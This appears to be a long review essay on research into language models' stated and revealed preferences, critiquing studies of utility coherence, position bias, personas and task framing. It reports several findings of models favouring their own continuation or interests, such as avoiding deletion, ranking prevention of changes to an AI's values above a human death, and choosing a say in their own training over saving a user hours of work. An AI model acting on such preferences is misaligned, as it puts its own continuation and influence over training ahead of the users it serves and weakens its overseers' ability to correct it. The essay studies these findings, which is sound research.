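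These rates are more fragile than the rankings. If two curves have the same slope a, the rate between them is exp((b_Y − b_X)/a), so small differences in utility can produce large ratios. With a slope of 0.2, a gap of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one. Any mixing of personas in the batch also affects the rate. If one persona treats all lives alike and another strongly favours one country, the fitted rate may well fall in between and match neither persona's preferences.

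### Choices that the model has to carry out

In *Utility Engineering*, models stated preferences between outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, but their choices had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), the model names its choice of task on the first line of its reply and then has to do that task. The study includes three experiments and covers 20 models from ten providers, all at temperature 1.

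In the first, the model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Some jobs were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. In the second, it chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora, and the researchers derived the other 20 from what models write when free to write anything. In the third, the model chose between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, and began work on one. The researchers cut those replies off after 300 tokens to save money, but the models weren't told this before they chose.

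Most models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. Nearly all preferred the 20 free-writing questions to the rest, and they avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. On the Quora questions, as models became more capable, their preferences grew stronger and the share of triples that formed a cycle fell. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of that share was −0.67.

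This design appears to record one choice per pair, whereas Autenrieth used the majority of ten answers. This makes its cycle rate better at detecting a model that alternates between personas. The 60/40 mixture would produce a cycle in 24% of triples, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. The falling rate is therefore some evidence that the more capable models do not switch much between opposed personas from one call to the next.

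The common scale for the 200 questions is partly an assumption, though. The researchers sorted the questions into 20 sets of ten and compared questions only within a set, so regularisation, not the model's choices, determines how the sets line up with each other.

### Indifference, or a habit of picking the first option

Averaging over both orders removes a model's preference for a letter, but an even split still has to be interpreted. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum rose to $10,000, and it took the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose. Across many models, the fitted utilities predicted new choices better when the researchers treated such cases as an even split. Longer series of offers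 with varying sums, known as value ladders, test for indifference more strictly.

The interpretation is plausible for the car, but an even split can also come from a habit of picking one letter without weighing the options, or from two personas who disagree and answer equally often. Comparing answers across both orders of the options shows whether the letter drove them. This comparison doesn't detect disagreeing personas, because their answers vary but still depend on the content of the options.

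Wang, Lobanova and colleagues handled position differently, by randomising the order and adding a term α to the Bradley–Terry model for the advantage of coming first. This term was often large. When two GDPval tasks were equally attractive, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first at odds of 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the second. The direction of the bias can also vary within one model: Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second option on the Quora questions and towards the first on GDPval. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases on average.

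Such a habit can produce cycles without any conflict of preferences. If A is listed before B, B before C, and C before A, a model that always takes the first option picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. When the researchers left out the strongly biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the Quora questions and to −0.25 on GDPval. The GDPval correlation, across 13 models, could easily be chance. The researchers regard the unfiltered results as more representative because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair if the aim is to predict behaviour, but cycles that come from always taking the first option aren't evidence about a model's preferences or about how many decision-makers it contains.

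### What stayed the same about the persona

In the main experiments of both studies, the prompt gave the model no role. Mazeika and colleagues presented two outcomes and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" *AI Revealed Preferences* told the model to pick a task to complete, or to pick the question or task it would prefer. The Assistant persona therefore presumably made the choices throughout, but neither study checked which character was answering.

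The wording of some outcomes in *Utility Engineering* makes it less certain that a model's choices reflect one stable decision-maker. Becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or receiving a horse makes little sense for a chatbot, whereas another outcome concerns saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion. A model might answer the first kind of question as an imagined human and the second as an AI. This is speculation, but repeated answers to the same pair couldn't reveal such a switch.

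Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depend on how the questions are presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the instruction, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long passages of unrelated programming material. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, and far more than randomly generated utilities did.

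None of the changes gives a model much reason to adopt a different persona. A chat model that has just fixed some code, for example, is still in the helpful assistant role. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. When they placed such choices inside writing tasks, the utilities shifted far more than under rewording.

A high correlation is also weaker evidence of a single persona than it looks, because different personas can have nearly the same utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as American politicians, with instructions such as "You are Joe Biden", its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98. The correlation between Sanders and Donald Trump was 0.13, so changing only the role can also produce very different utilities.

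### The case for a property of the model

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in the models themselves, and they base this on more than goodness of fit. They sampled the answers independently, so the models had no earlier turns to copy. Coherence also grows with scale, which would be hard to explain if models merely repeated scattered biases from their training text. The utilities also carry over to other kinds of question. In larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. When the largest models could answer freely, for example about which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the network's internal activations, and did so more accurately in larger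 models.

This is good evidence that the answers aren't haphazard. Something that the separate calls have in common must be producing the order. The calls share the weights, but under a fixed prompt they probably also share the Assistant persona, and a larger model may just be better at playing one character consistently. Mazeika and colleagues treat the utilities obtained under "You are Joe Biden" as a simulation of Biden and those obtained without a role as the model's own. One can reasonably defend this distinction because the default needs no instruction and is what most users meet. But the fitted utilities don't themselves support it, because the same formula produces both sets.

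Wang, Lobanova and colleagues accept that a model's behaviour largely follows the persona it has adopted, but argue that a dislike of tedious work conflicts with being a helpful assistant. Developers train models to do such work, and customers pay for it. They therefore describe many of the preferences as emergent, meaning that the goals of training don't readily explain them, and compare them to people's private preferences.

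The conflict may be smaller than they suggest. Their prompt lets the model choose which of two lists to sort, so choosing the shorter one doesn't deny anyone help. A character built from human writing could also be fully helpful and still find alphabetising dull. If Marks and colleagues are right about how post-training shapes the Assistant, an aversion to tedium may be part of its persona even if its developers didn't intend it.

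The agreement between models also fits both readings. Two models' rankings of the ten Quora categories typically correlated at about 0.79, and their rankings of the nine GDPval sectors at about 0.53. *Utility Engineering* found that utilities converge as models grow and suggests overlapping pre-training data as the cause. But the rankings would also agree if ten companies have trained their models to play much the same assistant. Comparing each chat model with its base model, the version before post-training, would help separate the two explanations, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had no access to the base models.

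## Inconsistency when the persona stays the same

A model could keep the same persona and still pick soup over salad in one call and salad over soup in the next, because the order of the options, the wording of the question or the random sampling differed. A reversal is evidence of a change of persona only if it is larger than these effects or follows a different pattern.

### Order, chance and wording

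The order of options can considerably affect which one a model chooses. In one experiment in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models chose among three products. Being listed first lowered a product's chance of being picked by 16 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. Content mattered more than order, since having the highest rating raised the chance by about 74 points or more.

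Chance alone also produces reversals. If a model is equally likely to pick either of two options, and a researcher asks it ten times on Monday and ten times on Tuesday, the share of answers choosing the first option will differ between the two days by about 18 percentage points on average. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this noise, but repeating the question then adds little information.

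Wording effects are harder to classify. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models picked a premium option 248% more often when the prompt described the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal one, and 36% more often when they paid with a gift card instead of a checking account. Choosing differently for a treat need not be inconsistent. As with Erna and the last apple, the act itself may differ, since buying a treat isn't the same as restocking a cupboard.

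The effect in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) is harder to justify. Models learned that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, which doesn't imply that people prefer Tenits as a currency. The models still became 0.72 standard deviations more willing to take a safe option when it paid in the currency people had chosen. The effect shrank as following the crowd meant giving up more.

### Adding a third option

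The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the relative preference between two options stay the same when a third is added or removed (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). For example, if Ann prefers soup to a sandwich, she should still prefer soup to a sandwich when salad is also available.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested whether adding an option changes the top choice of Jev, an online service that assigns a probability to each option on a list. In one task, sorting banking questions into categories, adding a category changed Jev's top choice in 5–6% of cases, or in 15% if the new category was a clone of an existing one. On contested questions, the rates rose to 14–16% and 31%, respectively. The banking questions have correct answers, so the rates may not carry over to preferences.

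The added option mostly took probability from whichever option it resembled. Psychologists have found the opposite in people, a pattern called the *attraction effect*. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines it as people switching from option y to option x after the menu gains a decoy that is clearly worse than x but not clearly worse than y.

The two effects have different implications for the number of choosers. Suppose one persona answers 60% of calls and always wants soup, while another answers 40% and always wants a sandwich. If we add a second, nearly identical sandwich, the sandwich lover splits her choices between the two, and soup's lead over the original sandwich grows from 60:40 to 60:20. Neither persona has changed its mind. (A single undecided chooser would produce the same figures if her appetite for sandwiches varied from day to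 day.)

If both personas consider the extra sandwich worse than the original, neither will ever take it, so the shares should not change. If adding such a decoy does change them, personas taking turns at a fixed rate can't explain the shift. Buchanan and Foster observed such shifts when they added a plainly worse asset to a menu.

### Value ladders

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities that predicted choices between outcomes already used in the fit. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports a harder test of whether a model's preferences extend to new versions of those outcomes.

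They started from statements in the earlier study and identified one property that made each statement more or less worth choosing. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which gave a *value ladder* of seven tiers with the original in the middle. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides from the lab behind the study, gives an example in which the original statement is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The lowest tier is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

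Human reviewers found 35 ladders that needed revision. GPT-5.5 then checked all 146, and the researchers kept the 100 whose intended order it reliably recovered. This reduces the risk of mistaking a badly built ladder for inconsistency in a model, although adjacent tiers may still be hard to tell apart.

If a model prefers a higher tier, A+, to a lower tier, A, and prefers A to an unrelated statement, B, it should also prefer A+ to B. If it picks B over A+ instead, its preferences are circular, and the dealer who exploited the stamp collector could exploit the model in the same way.

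Ajayi and colleagues compared every tier with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each at a temperature of zero, with each option first in half the trials. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each consisting of seven win rates. A curve passes if it never falls as the tier rises:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

When the models chose between two tiers of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of the curves passed. In one case, GLM-4.5-Hybrid became less likely to choose a person's happiness over saving an alligator as the happiness increased.

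The study covered 16 model configurations. Six models appeared both with and without reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Curves that pass, without → with reasoning | Curves with a significant trend, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
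| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle-sized model beat the largest in both settings. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that models become more coherent as they get larger. Outside that family, reasoning helped only slightly or, for GLM, made results worse.

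The test behind the pass rate can be too lenient. A flat curve passes, so a model can pass by preferring B to all seven tiers, which shows no sensitivity to the ladder. Opus 4.6 had the best score, and its curves were notably flat. Reasoning also made significant trends rarer in all six models, so part of its benefit may come from flatter curves. The test can also be too harsh, because a fall from 90% to 80% counts as a failure even though the model prefers the ladder option both times and so has no cycle.

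The study's one finding about personas concerns the base version of GLM-4.5, for which only 10.1% of curves passed. MINT takes this as strong support for the view that a base model is a superposition of many personas. But the researchers scored the base model from its token probabilities, which rarely tie exactly, so tiny dips may have been enough to make its curves fail. A smoothly rising curve fitted the base model's win rates better than it fitted those of the average model in the study.

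Random switching between personas wouldn't explain the dips. If every persona prefers A+ to A, then every persona that picks A over B also picks A+ over B, so mixing personas at a fixed rate can't make A+ beat B less often than A does. A genuine dip must have a cause that depends on the question, such as an odd phrase in one tier or a persona that only some statements bring out.

Ajayi and colleagues note that failures were more common for religion and personal freedom than for life and species. They argue that noise would have spread the failures evenly across topics, and suspect that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. The evidence is thin because only one ladder covers religion and three cover personal freedom.

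### Principles and scenarios

A model may also endorse a principle and then choose against it. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared *stated preferences*, which they inferred from ten paraphrases of a general question, with choices in specific scenarios. They measured the gap as:

D = |Pr(principle in the scenarios) − Pr(principle when asked directly)|

The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both are about twice the 0.18 that two sets of ten coin tosses would produce, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

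Gu and colleagues call the scenario choices revealed preferences, but the scenarios were hypothetical too, so the study compares what a model says in general with what it says about an imagined case. In one scenario, the prompt says "You are Peter" and offers a choice between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is more attractive. The matching general question asks what *people* prioritise in a partner, and a model could answer that correctly and still choose differently as Peter. In another example, the model first considers sacrificing one life to save five, then two lives to save five. It can change its answer between these cases without contradicting itself. Because the scenarios assign roles, some of the gap between general and scenario answers may also come from a change of persona.

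In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed that the match between a model's stated values and its choices in dilemmas depends heavily on which answers are permitted. They had 24 models rank 16 values, first by comparing them in the abstract and then by resolving dilemmas. When the models had to choose a side in both parts, the two rankings of Llama 3.1 405B correlated at about 0.2. When the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because weak preferences dropped out of the ranking. A forced choice can thus make a model with no clear preference look as if it contradicts itself. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas as well brought the correlation close to zero or below for many models, because too few firm choices remained.

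### Separating preferences from beliefs

If a model diagnoses an illness, it may consider the illness likely, or it may consider a missed case very costly. A change in its diagnoses could come from either. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separated the two by asking for a probability in one call and a decision in another. The model could diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. With p as the stated probability of illness, the expected costs are:

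- diagnosing illness: (1 − p) × c_FP
- ruling it out: p × c_FN
- deferring: c_defer

Here c_FP measures how bad a false alarm is, and c_FN measures how bad a missed case is. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, diagnosing illness is better than ruling it out once p exceeds 20%. Yamin and colleagues estimated the ratios of c_FN to c_FP that best explained each model's decisions, assuming that a model is more likely, but not certain, to choose the action with the lower expected harm.

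For four models across four medical problems, the fitted error penalties and stated probabilities reproduced 61–82% of decisions. The penalties the models reported when asked in general terms reproduced only 24–58%. In some settings a model almost always deferred, which is easy to fit but reveals little about how it weighs errors.

The researchers then added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt. The match rose to 85–100%, but the fitted costs changed, and the models behaved as if deferring had a higher cost. The patient, medical evidence and role stayed the same. A researcher who pooled the two sets of decisions would find conflicting preferences even though the models were never told to change persona.

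Other work supports at least some unity. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and used it to predict responses to new prompts. The predictions generally worked better for more capable models. This counts against the idea that a model produces each answer independently, though a model could hold the same belief across prompts without having a single set of preferences.

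*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tests how models trade one aim against another. The prompt tells the model to pick 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise its points, which equal the number it picks. Picking 3 also brings a threat, such as deletion or reduced computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. (One of the six versions instead offers free time for picking 2.) A model that weighs points against the threat should stop picking 3 at some severity and not pick it again at higher ones.

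Eight models each played six versions of the game. Of the 48 combinations of model and version, five showed what the researchers consider meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no trade-off. The researchers conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures, which seems too strong. Claude Opus 4.1 avoided any risk of deletion and largely ignored the other threats, which fits a single ranking in which only deletion outweighs the points. Always picking 3 also follows the instructions. The researchers labelled 45.8% of the combinations unstable, but one dip across eleven severities can be enough for that label, and with 50 calls per severity, a dip can occur by chance.

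### Preferences that don't motivate

A person who badly wants a prize will usually work harder for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for the same effect in seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or adopting a policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

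The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a fictional competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each comparison used two entries by the same model, one written for an outcome it ranked high and one for an outcome it ranked low. A panel of three other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

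The entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7–53.6%. Even a prize of 1,000 human lives didn't produce better work than no prize. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

The models could have done better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons against entries from the same prompt without the appeal. Entries from prompts that called the model "world-class" won 61.2% against entries from prompts that called it "skilled". Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% against entries with no cause attached, so the models didn't simply ignore what their work would fund.

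Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, similarly found that five models gave donation advice that matched their preferences, and refused more often when asked to recommend donations to entities they liked less. They found no such effect on the models' performance on complex tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment when answering dedicated preference questions than when playing strategic games. In the other direction, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence at a task leading to a donation depends on who receives it.

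The competition result means that developers can't use utilities fitted to choice questions to predict how hard a model will work, but it doesn't show whether there is one decision-maker or several. The coherent ranking may appear only when the model answers choice questions, and not when it writes an essay. A good fit would then be evidence of one decision-maker for choice questions only. But a single decision-maker with real preferences could also produce this result. A conscientious doctor may like some patients more than others and still treat them all equally well, and post-training probably pushes the Assistant persona towards that kind of evenness. The model might also not believe that the sponsor is real.

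### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should leave a different pattern in the answers:

| Cause | Pattern in the answers | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | The same position wins on unrelated questions | Swap the options |
| Sampling | Reversals cluster on nearly even pairs | Repeat the question, then lower the temperature |
| Wording | The same phrase produces the same shift in fresh calls | Paraphrase the question and keep the facts fixed |
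| Third option | The shift disappears when the option leaves the menu | Compare a clone with a clearly inferior decoy |
| Values that don't extend | Win rates dip although the model ranks the tiers correctly | Rewrite the tier where the dip occurs |
| Changed belief | Stated probabilities move along with the choices | Ask for probabilities in a separate call |
| Questioning format | Choices are orderly, but other behaviour doesn't follow them | Give the model a task instead of a question |
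| Change of persona | Unrelated preferences shift together, towards a recognisable character | Add questions on which the suspected personas differ |

Of the causes of inconsistency, wording is the easiest to confuse with a change of persona, because a phrase can bring out a different persona. If the phrase "special treat" only makes a model buy premium goods, wording is the simpler explanation, but if it also changes the model's answers about tedious work or its own deletion, a different persona may be answering. The difference is hard to see when researchers ask each question in a fresh call, because no call contains two answers to compare. Asking several questions in one call solves that problem but lets earlier answers influence later ones.

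## Assigned roles and task contexts

To test the effect of a change of persona, a researcher can assign the model a role before the first question, or place the choice inside a task such as writing a news article, and then compare the batches of choices. The change may make a batch less consistent internally, which lowers its CCEI. It may also leave every batch consistent but make the batches disagree with one another, as the coffee drinker's and the tea drinker's choices do.

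### A plain agent, a biotechnologist and an economist

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a large loss of consistency. Wen adapted the budget test that Chen and colleagues had given to GPT-3.5 and ran it on o1-mini, a later OpenAI model. Initial instructions told the model to act as a plain agent, a biotechnology expert who cares about safety and ethics, or an economist who reasons about utility and costs. The model completed 100 runs of 25 budget decisions in each role, and Wen repeated the plain agent's runs.

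| Role | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Plain agent, second time | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen's explanation is that specialists pursue their own field's goals and lose sight of overall economic consistency. But pursuing a single goal doesn't cause GARP violations. A biotechnologist who put every point into safety would have a CCEI of 1, like the coffee drinker. To violate GARP, the expert would have to weigh safety differently from one question to the next.

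The figures are hard to trust. Wen doesn't define the violation counts, but they appear to be the number of runs out of 100 that had a violation. If so, the plain agent also failed most of its runs, so the specialist roles can't be the main reason for the failures. Wen compares these results with GPT's, quoting 3 violations and an average CCEI of 0.873, but Chen and colleagues reported averages of at least 0.997 for their main test. The two quoted numbers are also inconsistent with each other, because the 97 runs without a violation would each score 1, making the average at least 0.97.

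The expert's score is doubtful by the same arithmetic. Twelve runs without a violation would contribute 0.12 to its average of 0.127, leaving the other 88 runs with an average CCEI of about 0.008. In the study of physicians, simulated choosers who picked at random averaged 0.60, although on different budgets. It's hard to see how caring too much about safety could make anyone so much worse than random. A fault in reading the model's replies or computing the index seems more likely. For now, the better evidence comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, who found no significant change in CCEI under any of fourteen roles.

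### The student and the business traveller

A different persona can also produce orderly choices that favour different things. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had three models book hotel rooms in Hong Kong on behalf of a user. Each model made 240 choices between two rooms, which differed in price and in six amenities, such as the view and access to a private club. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry type of model in which a room's utility is the sum of the contributions of its features. The money value of a feature k, or the *willingness to pay* for it, is:

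WTP_k = −b_k / b_price

Here b_k is the utility the feature adds, and b_price is the change in utility from one more dollar on the bill, which is normally negative.

Some statistical models allow for several choosers with different tastes. Reusens and colleagues decided against using one because all the answers in a batch came from the same language model under the same prompt, and they treated the remaining variation as noise. They explicitly assumed a single decision-maker, an assumption most studies leave unstated.

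In some batches, the prompt described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. In others, it described a business traveler whose company paid for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable. The table gives the fitted value of club access in Hong Kong dollars. Human guests in an earlier study valued it at HK$437.

| Model | No information | Student | Business traveller |
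|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | −190 | 9,746 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 160 | 12,730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | none (always the cheapest room) | 92,562 |

Price alone predicts every choice Gemini makes for the student, so those choices are perfectly consistent. They still would not help predict what Gemini books for the business traveller.

The last figure in the table is implausible as a price, because no room in the test cost more than 3,200 dollars a night. Willingness to pay is a ratio with b_price in the denominator, so when price has little effect on a model's choices, b_price is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large. When the researchers also showed Gemini three earlier stays for which the business traveller had picked the more expensive room, b_price became positive, meaning that a higher price made Gemini more likely to choose a room. The formula then no longer gave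 a meaningful willingness to pay.

Changes unrelated to the user also shifted the values. Swapping the order of the two rooms lowered Llama's value for a harbour view from $511 to $193 and raised GPT-4o's from $116 to $365. A more glowing description of the view raised its value more than fourfold for both models. For club access, the persona had a far larger effect than room order, which lowered Llama's value from $1,874 to $1,529.

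The personas in this study describe the user, and the model remains an assistant throughout, so we should not conclude that a different decision-maker booked the business traveller's room. A good travel agent books a cheap room for a student and a comfortable one for an executive. If we pooled her bookings for both, she would appear to contradict herself, although her aim of pleasing the client never changed.

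### Biographies and positions

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave the persona to the model itself. Their models played the dictator game, in which player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps the whole pot, so a player A who cares only about money offers nothing. Most of the models offered close to half.

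The researchers then had the models play 60 fictional Americans, such as Kayla, a charming but sometimes competitive 54-year-old secretary from Dallas, Georgia. Across about 25,000 responses per model, the persona's identity explained between 1% and 6% of the variation in offers for six of the seven models, and about 65% for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 offered nothing without a persona but usually offered something with one, though less often when the persona had studied business or a technical subject.

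Another model, Mistral Small 3.1, played an accountant named Kathleen and offered 45%, explaining that this suited her professional values. The role changed the vocabulary of the explanation but hardly affected the decision.

These percentages probably understate how much a persona can change a model's choices. They compare the 60 personas only with each other, so if every persona had raised the offer by the same amount, the persona would have explained none of the variation. Ordinary Americans may also differ little in how they would split a pot. The evil persona in the experiment by Gilg and colleagues changed a model's preferences far more.

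Reframing the game changed the models' offers more than adding a biography did. When Cook and colleagues presented the same payoffs as a currency trade, in which a trader may offer a buyer a discount of p, both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. Llama 4 Scout's choice also depended on its role, as it recommended offering about 1% when advising player A but offered about 45% when told to be player A.

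Cook and colleagues conclude that personas steer models less reliably than framing does. This is right for the biographies they tried, but an instruction to be player A also assigns a role. When a model divides money, being told it is the player who keeps the money affects the split more than being told it is a secretary.

A jump from nothing to half looks like a complete change of values, but it may not be. The researchers describe player A's utility with a function that economists use for people who dislike inequality:

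v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share that A keeps. α measures how much A dislikes having more than B, and β how much A dislikes having less. For offers below half, v rises with p if α is greater than 0.5 and falls if α is smaller. Raising α from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore moves the best offer from nothing to half, which makes the size of a change in behaviour a poor measure of how different two choosers are.

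### The same question inside a writing job

Most users give a model a task without assigning it a role, and Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the task alone changes the model's preferences. Four versions of their prompt opened by naming the task context: a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. A choice between two options followed, and a final line told the model to reason within that context before answering A or B. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. The study collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens, but the overall patterns were the same when they had to answer immediately.

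In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", and two had factual answers (which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy). The models compared each pair 20 times in each order within each context.

The five contexts form ten pairs, so five models and six traits give 300 tests of whether context changed which countries won. Each test compares results for the same two countries in both contexts, such as France against Brazil in a news article and in a vlog, and adds up the differences over all 105 pairs of countries. The shift was significant in 37% of the tests, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance if context had no effect. The 37% may be too low, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the sum.

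The researchers ran the same test on Llama 3.3 70B after rewording the question and after changing the sampling temperature. Rewording produced a significant shift in 3 of 30 cells (10%) and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%), compared with 22 of 60 (37%) for task context. The temperature result is what chance would produce, and the rewording result involves too few cells to distinguish from chance. So the effect of context on this model is more than sensitivity to phrasing.

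A statistically significant shift need not be large or reflect a preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted significantly in 14 of 20 cells on the factual traits and in 19 of 40 on matters of taste. Life expectancy in Peru is the same whether one writes for Reddit or for a teacher, so some of these shifts must reflect how the model recalls facts or reasons about them. The sizes of the shifts look closer to what one would expect. The gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" countries and the rest moved by 1.9 places across contexts on matters of taste, but by only 0.4 on the factual traits.

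All five models ranked Global South countries higher than usual when writing a vlog, and Global North countries higher than usual under the neutral prompt. An earlier audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham reported that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North. Researchers who use a neutral prompt will tend to find more of this bias than a user would see in a vlog script.

The neutral prompt is one context among others. The models responded to it with formal, heavily hedged reasoning, closer to a school essay than to a Reddit post. Mazeika and colleagues used this kind of bare question to measure what they took to be the models' own values.

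### Fifty outcomes in five contexts

The second experiment applied the method of Mazeika and colleagues to 50 outcomes. These outcomes included lives saved in seven world regions, money gained or owed, animals saved, more computing power for an AI, nuclear war, and an AI preventing its own shutdown. The researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each context and fixed the utility of "no change" at zero in each.

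On average, the rankings from two contexts had a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. The figure is high partly because the outcomes are so varied that almost any chooser would put a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a debt and a debt above nuclear war. Among the human-life outcomes alone, the average correlation was 0.88, and the correlation for Qwen3-30B was only 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most.

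Yet in the average model, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one of the ten pairs of contexts. Each outcome therefore had ten chances to be counted. For a single pair, the share was 21.9%, and outcomes moved an average of 2.5 places out of 50.

On average, an outcome differed in 2.2 of its ten comparisons between contexts, or about 3.6 excluding outcomes that never moved. An outcome ranked differently in one context but steady in the other four would differ in four comparisons. The results therefore fit a shared ranking with exceptions in particular contexts, though other arrangements could give the same averages. The Reddit post was the most frequent source of exceptions, and pairs of contexts that included it had rank shifts 39% larger than other pairs.

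Exchange rates moved more than ranks. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in every context and then compared the largest of the five ratios with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. (These are ratios of utilities, not the exchange rates between quantities that Mazeika and colleagues computed.)

The factor of 2.47 overstates the typical difference because it compares the two most extreme of the five contexts. Between two contexts, the typical factor was 1.55. The ratio is also unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which is the same reason Gemini's willingness to pay became so large. When the researchers used 1 million or 100 million dollars as the yardstick, the value of a human life varied by a factor of about 1.9. The checks on rewording and temperature covered only the country questions,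 so it's unclear how much of this variation is noise in the estimates.

Some of the shifts matter regardless of the average. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of the seven world regions it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts. A developer who tested only the neutral prompt would have missed this.

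The more capable models weren't clearly steadier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest share of significant rank changes (33%) and Llama 3.1 8B the smallest (12%). But the average outcome moved about the same distance in both (2.6 and 2.7 places), so Claude's larger share may only reflect less noisy answers, which make shifts easier to detect. Claude's median exchange-rate factor was also higher (3.68 against 1.69), which is evidence of a real difference.

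### Who asks the question

The prompt can also specify who is asking. Anthropic published a test of this kind in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In interviews, the model had suggested changes to its situation, such as having a say in its training. The researchers then offered it a choice between one of these changes and saving a user several hours of work.

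Given a neutral question about which situation it would prefer, the model chose the change in 59% of cases. The rate rose to 83% when the prompt began with a statement that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. A note that models may undervalue their own welfare because of their training raised it to about 91%. (One sentence in the card swaps the last two figures, but the headline result and the pattern in the other models support this order.) Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 47% to 80% and then 90% across the same three versions.

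Mythos Preview's answers were steady within a framing. Anthropic asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and using both orders of the options, and the model departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. A researcher who used only one framing would have found a firm preference and had no reason to suspect that it depended on who was asking.

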